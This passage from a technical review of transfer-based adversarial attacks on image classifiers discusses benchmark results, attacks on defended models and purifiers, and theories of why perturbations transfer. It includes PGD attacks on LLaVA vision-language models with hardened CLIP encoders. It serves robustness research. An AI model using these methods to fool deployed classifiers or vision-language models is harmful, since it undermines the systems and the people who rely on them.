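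Reparameterised attacks often need longer runs. LTA computes 600 image gradients (four at each of 150 steps), compared with ten for MI-FGSM. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, raising the number of steps from 50 to 200 steadily improved transfer but worsened LPIPS and FID. For an attack without a firm pixel limit, the number of steps affects how visible the change is, so it can't be chosen on success alone.

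### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-like images resized to 224 by 224, with ε = 16/255, and most attacks used ResNet-50 as the source model. Iterative untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested the attacks on four convolutional networks (including the source), four transformers and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing (which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image) and three systems that clean the image before classifying it.

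The published averages include the source model, which makes attacks that transfer badly look better than they are. The table excludes the source model and gives the mean success rate in per cent for each group of targets.

| Attack | How it works | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One sign step | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| I-FGSM | Repeated sign steps | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
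| MI-FGSM | Sign steps with momentum | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| AI-FGTM | Tanh replaces the sign | 45.0 | 21.4 | 30.2 |
| DiffAttack | Searches a diffusion model's latent code | 49.9 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| LTP | Trained generator | 99.0 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| BFA | Disrupts internal features | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| MEF | Seeks a region where the loss stays high nearby | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| DeCoWA | Averages gradients over warped copies | 96.9 | 70.5 | 60.5 |
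| DRA | Fine-tunes the source model first | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| OPS | Averages gradients over randomly changed copies | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 |

Of the seven main attacks, only AI-FGTM is in the benchmark. DiffAttack, which is related to LTA, matches MI-FGSM on convolutional networks but does nearly twice as well on transformers. Its search has no built-in limit on pixel changes, so part of its lead over MI-FGSM may come from altering the images more.

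OPS's results weaken the case for LTA considerably. The two papers share seven undefended targets besides the source, and OPS beats LTA on every one, with a mean of 96.5% against 87.6%. OPS also keeps every change within 16 levels, a limit that LTA's images exceed. BFA's similar results in the two papers suggest that this comparison is fair. *Latent Transfer Attack* did not compare LTA with OPS, so LTA's lead on transformers in that paper doesn't show that a latent code is necessary for transferring well to them.

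Warps work better for computing gradients than as the attack itself. DeCoWA elastically bends copies of the image, averages their gradients and then adds an ordinary pixel perturbation to the unbent original. It fooled the other convolutional networks 96.9% of the time, whereas stAdv, which uses the warp as the attack, transferred less than 10% of the time in tests by Bhattad and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and stopping rules, but the gap is very large.

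The benchmark's targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen wrong label and run for 300 steps, also include a tanh attack, the local-mixup attack of Liu and Lyu. Its average success rate, including the source model, was 8.7%, while the best method in its category that was designed for targeted attacks reached 41.3%. On its own source model, it produced the chosen label only 34.3% of the time, while most of the other attacks did so nearly 100% of the time. Its settings may not have suited the test, and the result is weak evidence about the tanh itself.

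### What the benchmark criticises and what it leaves open

Wang and colleagues mainly complain that new attacks are often compared with weak baselines. Their examples are AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which both replace the sign function and score below VMI-FGSM. AI-FGTM also scores below MI-FGSM, which was already available when it came out in 2020. Comparing it with VMI-FGSM is a little unfair, since that attack came a year later. Attacks that transform the input are often compared only with gradient-based attacks, which as a group usually transfer less well.

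They also recommend newer pretrained weights, which make ResNets harder to fool, and ask researchers to save adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, so that the results account for the rounding of pixel values. Many recent attacks calculate several gradients per step, so they want papers to report how much computation each attack uses. Attacks from different categories can often work together, so they would rather researchers test combinations than treat every method as a competing alternative.

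The benchmark uses only one budget, counts ordinary errors as successes and takes most of its results from a single source model. Its ranking may well change under other conditions, as the order of BFA and MEF did.

The earlier benchmark, *BlackboxBench*, covers 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks published up to 2023, with 14,950 evaluations. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of images hardly matters, since the attacks ranked in the same order on five random sets of 1,000 images, with one image per class. Their best untargeted transfer attack was SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image. Combining SIA with a group of source models raised success to 78.5%, the best of the 98 pairs of methods they tried.

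SIA averages 71.1% in the 2026 benchmark, behind OPS at 91.2% and DRA at 86.4%. Zheng and colleagues had also tested DRA but preferred SIA. Different budgets or targets could explain the change, since DRA depends heavily on a large ε.

*BlackboxBench* includes none of the seven main attacks, so neither benchmark covers the original Carlini–Wagner attack, HAAM, procedural noise, stAdv, ReColorAdv or LTA. For these six, the evidence on transfer comes from separate papers, each with its own choice of baselines.

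### Transfer between defended models

Adversarial examples seldom transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models, even when the architecture is the same. At ε = 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, although a direct attack on the latter succeeded 32.2% of the time. None of the seven attacks they tried exceeded 2.2% when transferred from the ordinary to the adversarially trained model. Zheng and colleagues had similarly found earlier that an adversarially trained ConvNeXt was a better source of attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than an ordinary ResNet-50 was.

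Transfer between hardened classifiers of different architectures is still low, averaging 5.8% for PGD and 5.9% for OPS. PGD does as well here as OPS, the specialised attack, although OPS has an advantage on ordinary networks.

To allow for targets that resist all attacks, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of the same attack run directly on the target. When transferred from a hardened Swin-B to a hardened ViT-B, PGD succeeds 13.6% of the time and OPS 13.8%. When run directly on that ViT-B, PGD succeeds 42.0% of the time but OPS only 17.4%. The normalised rates are therefore 32% for PGD and 79% for OPS, and OPS looks far more transferable only because it is worse at attacking the target directly. The measure is useful for comparing targets under one attack, but not for comparing attacks.

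The PGDTransfer attack targets purifiers, the group of cleaning defences that includes DiffPure. It runs PGD through a fast diffusion purifier and an ordinary ResNet-50 together, averaging over five random runs of the purifier at each of 40 steps. The resulting images fooled eight other purifier systems 58% to 96% of the time at ε = 4/255, compared with 5% to 33% for PGD run on the classifier alone. Those eight systems ranged from simple blurring and JPEG compression to recent diffusion methods.

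These figures don't measure transfer in the usual sense, because every system had the same ResNet-50 behind its purifier and the attacker had full access to it. The attack only had to work against a different purifier. An attacker who didn't know the classifier either would presumably do much worse. The purifiers also caused the classifier to misclassify 2% to 13% of unaltered images. For DiffPure the figure was 4.8%, so ordinary PGD's 6.0% success rate against it comes almost entirely from these errors. PGDTransfer's 63.6% success rate is far above DiffPure's error rate on unaltered images.

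The choice of purifier to attack through mattered a great deal, as images made using a simple averaging filter fooled the DiffPure system only 7.4% of the time. The experiment gives good evidence that breaking one strong purifier helps against others, provided that the attacker knows the classifier. It doesn't compare PGDTransfer with any of the seven main attacks, so we can't tell whether smooth or structured changes would survive cleaning better at this small budget.

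### Vision-language models

The same study tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, with the ordinary CLIP image encoder and three versions trained to resist attacks. The language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder stayed the same. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps at ε = 4/255 and counted how often the model's answer became wrong. The table gives success rates in per cent, and each row is for the encoder they used to generate the adversarial images.

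| Built on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ordinary) | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Images built on the ordinary encoder almost never fooled a hardened one. Transfer rates between hardened encoders were also low, but some came close to those of a direct attack. Images built on FARE fooled the SimCLIP system 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. All three hardened encoders are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but this shared origin can't fully explain the pattern, because images built on CLIP itself almost never transferred to them.

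This test used only PGD, so it doesn't show whether a reparameterised attack would transfer better between such models. The PrismVLM test of Tao and colleagues doesn't show this either, because both of its attacks change pixels directly and the attacker had full access to the model. A useful next test would run PGD and either LTA or a colour attack on one encoder, then try the images on the others. Both attacks should have the same limit on pixel changes or be detected by people equally often.

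## Why some perturbations transfer: the explanations and their tests

Success rates show how often a target model fails on images that an attacker built for another model, but not why it fails. Most explanations make claims about two quantities. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the loss gradients of the source and target models at the original image, and let φ be the angle between them. If the attacker moves the image a distance $r$ along $g_S$, the target's loss rises by at least

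$$r\,\lVert g_T \rVert_2 \cos\varphi \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2,$$

where β is the fastest rate at which the target's gradient changes as the image moves. Transfer is therefore likely when the two gradients are similar and the target's gradient stays fairly constant along the way. The similarity can be modest. For a 224-by-224 colour image, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.1 is already far above chance.

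*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models to resist transfer, derives upper and lower bounds on transfer from the same two quantities: the similarity of the models' gradients and β, a limit on how fast those gradients change with the input. A linear model is the limiting case with β = 0. The lower bound uses the smallest gradient similarity over all possible inputs, which for real networks is probably too small to guarantee any transfer. Experiments are needed to show how similar and how constant the gradients are in practice.

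### Linear models with similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights should also be aligned with another's. This explanation predicts that models will often misclassify the same images and assign them the same wrong class.

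They tested the prediction on MNIST examples that had fooled a maxout network. When softmax regression, a linear model, also misclassified an example, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to the distance from learned centres and is much less linear. The paper's other figures imply that about 65% of the examples fooled softmax regression and 29% fooled the RBF network.

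The linear model agrees more, as predicted. But the RBF network's 54.3% is also far above the 11% expected from choosing among the nine wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so any reasonable model would misclassify a damaged 4 as a 9.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, report a comparison that bears more directly on the idea. They ran FGSM on fully connected MNIST networks of different depths. Examples from a network with no hidden layers, which is a linear model, fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time, compared with only 44.8% for examples from a network with four hidden layers. The eight-layer network was the worst source of all. Puzzlingly, the paper gives all its MNIST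 networks a test accuracy above 98%, which is more than a linear classifier normally reaches.

### The boundary-tilting objection

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument relies on the number of inputs, because a sign step changes a linear model's output in proportion to that number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reply that the model's ordinary output grows too, so the ratio of the change to the output stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. An attacker had to change a typical pixel by about 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1 to fool either one on 99% of images, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

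This shows that resolution alone makes no difference, but it is weaker evidence about dimension, because enlarging an image mostly adds near-copies of existing pixels. If the new inputs were independent and varied around zero, the ordinary output would typically grow only with the square root of their number, and the effect of the sign step would grow faster.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples, which shows that linearity is not enough to make a model vulnerable. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker who follows its weights has to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, at which point a person would change the label too.

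One proposed explanation is that adversarial examples arise when the class boundary lies close to the training images. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they hardly vary in some directions. A classifier's boundary can tilt along such a direction until it lies very near the images, without any loss of accuracy.

The tilting account is meant to explain vulnerability, and it does not obviously predict transfer. Since the data barely constrain the tilt, two models could tilt in different directions. They would most likely share the direction from one class's average image to the other's.

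In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) shifted MNIST 3s and 7s towards the other class's average by an L2 distance of 4, without using a model to choose the direction. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network still classified 76% correctly. The shift sometimes leaves a faint trace of the other digit, so these attacks are not subtle. A single direction set by the data explains a good deal of the transfer between simple models, but less of the transfer to convolutional networks, which most image attacks target.

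### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

A network of rectifiers (ReLUs) is made of many linear pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to compute every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. If the linear hypothesis held exactly, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece.

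Each original image and its FGSM image were many pieces apart. For a normally trained network, the line towards the FGSM image crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random line of the same length. The ratio varied widely and was below 1 for a quarter of the images.

Crossing many pieces would not matter if they all had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was over 250% of the original gradient. They conclude that the hypothesis's basic assumption is false. They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces along a line than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis as an explanation of vulnerability.

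The 250% figure is less of a problem for transfer than it seems, because it combines changes in the gradient's length with changes in its direction. A gradient that grew to 3.5 times its original length without changing direction would give the same figure, and FGSM's perturbation would still be the best one. A few images with tiny original gradients can also dominate an average. The cosine between the gradients would have been more informative.

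A ReLU network is exactly linear over tiny distances and very non-linear over large ones. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) argue in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that it is almost linear at the intermediate distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example.

MALT uses this idea to choose which wrong class to aim for. On a linear model, the distance to a class is the gap between its logit and the true class's logit, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. A class 2 logits behind with a gradient difference of length 1 is at distance 2. A class 5 logits behind with a gradient difference of length 5 is at distance 1, so it is the better target despite its lower score. AutoAttack's targeted attacks instead take the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On nine hardened models, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and lowered accuracy by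 at most 0.07 points more. On ImageNet, it took about a fifth of the time.

This success shows that the gradient at the original image ranks the classes well, which requires much less than near-linearity. Melamed and colleagues also found that the gradient hardly changed in random directions and changed more in adversarial ones. They had predicted that the change would not grow with input dimension, and it was about the same size on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, which has about a fiftieth as many input dimensions. Their proof covers only two-layer networks with smooth activations and data confined to a linear subspace.

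Both sets of measurements may well be right. Melamed and colleagues measured only hardened models, which Sotoudeh and Thakur had found to be more linear than ordinary ones. Most transfer experiments use ordinary models. Melamed and colleagues leave the effect of near-linearity on transfer to future work.

Linearity could help explain transfer for any attack that follows pixel gradients, including FGSM, AI-FGTM and Carlini–Wagner. It gives no particular reason to expect a warp or a colour curve to transfer better than a sign step, and none of these experiments included either kind of attack.

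### Linear backpropagation

If adversarial examples transfer because models resemble the same linear classifier, a more linear source model should produce examples that transfer better. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. This made the network less accurate, so they tried fine-tuning it. Finally, they kept the network intact and ignored the same ReLUs only when calculating gradients, a method they call linear backpropagation (LinBP).

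Suppose a unit receives an input of −1, so its ReLU outputs 0. A pixel feeds the unit with a weight of 3, and the later layers pass back a gradient of 2. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies these by the ReLU's slope, which is 0 for negative inputs, so the pixel gets no gradient through this unit. LinBP uses a slope of 1 and gives the pixel a gradient of 6, even though a small change to the pixel would not affect the unit's output.

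The table gives success rates in per cent at ε = 0.03, on the source and on a wide ResNet.

| Gradient taken from | FGSM, source | FGSM, wide ResNet | I-FGSM, source | I-FGSM, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 66.7 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 64.3 |
| ReLUs removed | 45.0 | 28.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 |
| ReLUs removed, best fine-tuning | 82.3 | 55.4 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| LinBP | 92.5 | 55.6 | 100.0 | 91.6 |

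On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 source and five other networks as targets, LinBP raised I-FGSM's mean success rate from 38.6% to 75.5% at ε = 0.05 and from 22.2% to 46.2% at ε = 0.03. Guo and colleagues used only images that every target classified correctly, so ordinary errors do not inflate these figures. But the gain may depend on the type of target, since LinBP did poorly against a vision transformer in tests by Yu and colleagues.

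The linear explanation does not easily account for the first column of the table. A single step along LinBP's incorrect gradient fooled the source model far more often than a single step along the model's true gradient. The true gradient must therefore have been a poor guide to the source model's own behaviour over a distance of ε. LinBP may work by giving a less erratic gradient, whether or not the source and target resemble the same linear classifier.

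### Linear or merely smooth?

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, make that case. (They are not the team behind GUAP.) A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, which could make gradients unstable. LinBP removes the jump by making the slope constant. Their own version, ConBP, uses a slope that rises gradually:

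$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-bu}},$$

where $u$ is the unit's input and $b$ is 0.5. The unit in the example above gets a slope of 0.38, and the pixel gets a gradient of about 2.3. A very large $b$ would bring back the ReLU's jump, while a $b$ near zero would make the slope constant, as in LinBP.

The slopes of different numbers of ReLUs in a VGG-19 were replaced, starting from the later layers. The table gives the mean attack success rate on six other ImageNet networks, compared with 37.7% for ordinary I-FGSM.

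| ReLUs replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP | 38.5 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| ConBP | 37.0 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 54.6 |

Zhang and colleagues describe ConBP as consistently equal to or better than LinBP, but LinBP is ahead with one and three ReLUs. Almost all their individual results are whole percentages, so they probably tested only about 100 images, and differences of a few points could be chance. With nine or more ReLUs, more linearity made transfer worse while more smoothing made it better, and this difference is much too large to be chance.

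On ResNet-50, most of LinBP's gain over I-FGSM appears only with a correction that LinBP includes for networks with skip connections. The correction shrinks the gradient passing through the altered layers, which would otherwise swamp the gradient passing through the skip connections. At ε = 0.05, I-FGSM succeeded 38.2% of the time, LinBP without the correction 45.8%, and LinBP with it 73.4%. ConBP reached 75.2% without the correction and about 83% with it.

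The experiment does not quite isolate smoothness, because ConBP also passes back gradient that a ReLU would block, and this extra gradient may be what improves transfer. One way to test this would be to backpropagate with a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0.4 for negative ones, which lets the blocked gradient through but keeps a jump in slope at zero. If the resulting attacks transferred as well as ConBP's, smoothness would not be the cause.

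Wu and colleagues smoothed the gradient without altering the network. They added random noise to the image many times and averaged the resulting gradients, which approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the loss. The averaged gradient was more closely aligned with the target's gradient, and their cosine similarity kept rising as more samples were averaged. For I-FGSM attacks built on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-152, averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% with the same 100 gradient calculations per image. For one image, they isolated the part of the source's gradient that averaging removes. A small step in that direction fooled the source, but even a large step did not fool the target.

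Later results fit this account. OPS and MEF, two of the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark, combine gradients from many altered copies of the image. In the 2026 tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, plain PGD transferred far better from a hardened transformer than from an ordinary ResNet-50, although the two models also differ in architecture.

*TRS* is consistent with this, even though it trains models to be smooth in order to reduce transfer, because it also trains them to have dissimilar gradients. Smoothness lets the similarity or dissimilarity of the gradients at the original image persist along the attacker's path, so it helps the attacker if the gradients are similar and the defender if they are not.

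Some reparameterised attacks may smooth gradients automatically, because they multiply the pixel gradient by $J^\top$, which adds up the gradients of all the pixels that a parameter controls. If 100 pixels have the same useful gradient plus independent noise, the sum has 100 times the useful part but only 10 times the noise. HAAM and LTA combine the gradients of neighbouring pixels, and ReColorAdv combines the gradients of pixels with similar colours.

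LTA's results are weak evidence for this. In Wu and colleagues' tests, I-FGSM with VGG sources reached only 11–17% on the larger ResNets and on DenseNets, whereas LTA had its best results with a VGG-16 source. But LTA also made its largest changes with that source, so the size of the changes may be the real reason. Guo, Zhang and Wu and their colleagues all worked with pixel attacks. A simple check that requires no attack would be to compare the cosine between $J J^\top g_S$ and $g_T$ with the cosine between $g_S$ and $g_T$.

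### Overfitting the source model

Dong and colleagues blamed overfitting for I-FGSM's poor transfer. They liken the source model to training data and the target model to test data, and argue that a long search exploits quirks of the source that other models lack. Sharma and colleagues also describe making a transferable example as a generalisation problem.

If this explanation is right, more steps should eventually reduce transfer. I-FGSM's transfer did fall by more than half when Tao, Dai and colleagues increased the number of steps from two to twenty. Wu and colleagues' results fit the prediction less clearly. The table gives their success rates in per cent at ε = 15 levels. The last column is for the averaged gradient, with 20 samples at each of five steps.

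| Source and target | FGSM | I-FGSM, 5 steps | I-FGSM, 100 steps | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 47.6 | 58.7 | 62.2 | 82.2 |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 49.2 |

Attacks made on DenseNet-121 transferred better with repeated steps than with a single step. Attacks made on VGG-13 transferred worse with five steps than with one, but better with a hundred than with either. The images may differ between experiments, but simple overfitting does not predict this pattern. Guo and colleagues' I-FGSM also transferred much better than FGSM on CIFAR-10, after 100 steps. Step size is one possible reason for the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' five steps of 5 levels add up to more than the budget, so a pixel's perturbation can change direction and still finish at its limit. With T steps of ε/T, it can reach the limit only if every step goes in the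 same direction.

Suppose that overfitting does occur. Restricting the attacker's parameters could then act as regularisation, in the same way that a simpler model can generalise better from few examples. Split the source's gradient into a part $c$ that the target shares and a perpendicular part $s$ that it does not, with lengths 1 and 3. The whole gradient has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with the shared part. Now confine the search to a subspace that retains a fraction $p$ of the squared length of $c$ and a fraction $q$ of that of $s$. If the retained parts are still perpendicular, the cosine becomes

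$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p + 9q}}.$$

A random subspace with a tenth of the dimensions keeps about a tenth of both the shared part and the rest, and the cosine falls to 0.10. A subspace that keeps 80% of the shared part and 10% of the rest raises the cosine to 0.61. This second subspace also lowers the initial rate of gain on the source from 3.2 to 1.3, so the attack is stronger on other models but weaker on its source. Having few parameters therefore helps only if the permitted patterns favour what the models share.

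To isolate this effect, researchers would need to hold the source model, loss, optimiser, number of steps and size of the change constant, and vary only the patterns the attacker can use. They could compare four versions:

- a search over all pixels;
- the reparameterised attack itself;
- an attack with the same number of random patterns;
- a linear copy of the attack, which keeps the Jacobian it had at the start.

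If the restricted attack beats the random patterns, the choice of patterns matters, and if it beats the linear copy, non-linearity matters. Researchers should also record the source model's loss after every step to test the regularisation explanation, which predicts that the restricted attack will fool the target more often than the pixel search at the same source loss.

The papers on the seven main attacks do not make this comparison. The closest evidence is that LTA kept improving long after ten steps, the number at which MI-FGSM did best. Regularisation would predict this, but LTA's changes to the image also became more visible. The original Carlini–Wagner attack, whose tanh lets every pixel change independently, shows no sign of transferring better than PGD.

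### Directions that models share

Tramèr and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial directions two models share. For each image, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that would each raise the source model's loss by at least a set amount. They proved that at most $1/a^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $a$ with the gradient. The limit is 25 directions for $a = 0.2$ and 44 for $a = 0.15$.

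For two fully connected MNIST networks, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the source, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, although random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time.

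The well-known figure of 25 shared dimensions therefore applies only to the simpler pair of networks. It shows how far an attacker can stray from one good direction and still succeed. It doesn't mean that the models share 25 separate weaknesses, because when the number of directions reaches its maximum of $1/a^2$, they add up exactly to the source's gradient, and each is a fragment of it. The attacker had plenty of room to stray, since the perturbations had an L2 length of 5, a typical change of 0.18 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1.

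They also measured how close the models' decision boundaries are. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the source's. An attack that goes slightly past the first boundary will usually cross the second, which fits the effect of κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack. Adversarial training of the target increased the gap between the boundaries only to 0.63. That result has not held up for modern hardened models. In the 2026 tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, examples from an ordinary network almost never fooled them.

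Wu and colleagues object that similarity between two models is symmetric, whereas transfer depends on which model is the source. With five steps, I-FGSM examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. Similarity can therefore be only part of the explanation. In the expression at the start of this section, the cosine is the same in both directions, but the gradient's length and rate of change are properties of the target. One model can also have a noisier gradient, which makes it a worse source.

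The strongest evidence that transfer is not inevitable is a dataset that Tramèr and colleagues built from MNIST 3s and 7s by altering two pixels near the centre. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and separate the classes perfectly.

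Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, an attacker could still easily fool the linear model with an ordinary gradient perturbation and the quadratic model by flipping the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. Transfer therefore depends on models learning the same features, and models can be accurate and vulnerable even when they learn different ones. The near-zero transfer between ordinary and hardened networks in 2026 might be a naturally occurring example of vulnerable models learning different features.

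Shared directions could explain why one procedural noise pattern or learned filter works on several networks, particularly since noise settings that did well on one network usually did well on others. However, Tramèr and colleagues applied their method, which starts from the gradient of a single image, only to digits and Android malware. They did not test whether Perlin noise, smooth waves or a decoder's patterns lie mostly in the space that ImageNet models share.

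### Low frequencies

A narrower proposal is that the shared directions are mostly smooth. Sharma and colleagues ran relevant experiments in which they kept only some of a perturbation's frequencies. Each frequency mask defines a reparameterised attack with a linear function, so comparing masks of equal size is close to the comparison with random patterns described above.

The low-frequency mask outperformed the others whether it kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of the 299 frequencies along each axis. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and enlarging it, gave similar results. These results fit the calculation with $p$ and $q$, in which the choice of patterns matters more than their number.

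The low-frequency version transferred better than an unrestricted momentum attack to hardened models, but no better between ordinary models. It also did well against systems that clean the image before passing it to a hardened classifier, including the winning defence from a 2017 competition. That defence gave the classifier no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations.

The advantage disappeared in several other cases:

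- In direct attacks on an ordinary model, the restriction made the attack weaker.
- In direct attacks on a hardened model, it helped with a single step, but not with ten unless the attacker had to reach a chosen class.
- When transferring to unfamiliar hardened models with a chosen class, neither version succeeded.
- On CIFAR-10 there was no gain, probably because a 32-pixel image has too few frequencies for the restriction to matter.

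Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not help them transfer between ordinary models, which counts against the idea that smooth directions are simply the ones all models share. Sharma and colleagues argue that the defences had learned to resist high-frequency perturbations but had little effect on low-frequency ones. If so, the advantage comes from a gap in the defended models' training, which training on smooth perturbations might close.

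This could account for the success of several attack families against older hardened models. Adversarial training gave limited protection against Perlin noise, and IDATA fooled four adversarially trained networks about three times as often as a pixel attack did. The explanation does not account for HAAM's lead, because all of HAAM's targets were ordinary models.

Direct tests on reparameterised attacks mostly count against the idea that smooth changes transfer better. Confining IDATA's changes to low frequencies and blurring LTA's code both reduced transfer, although they also made the changes less visible. Reducing the blurring in AI-FGTM improved its results against defended models. Warnecke and Rieck's learned filters amplify the finest detail in an image, the opposite of a smooth change, yet they still transfer well between ordinary networks.
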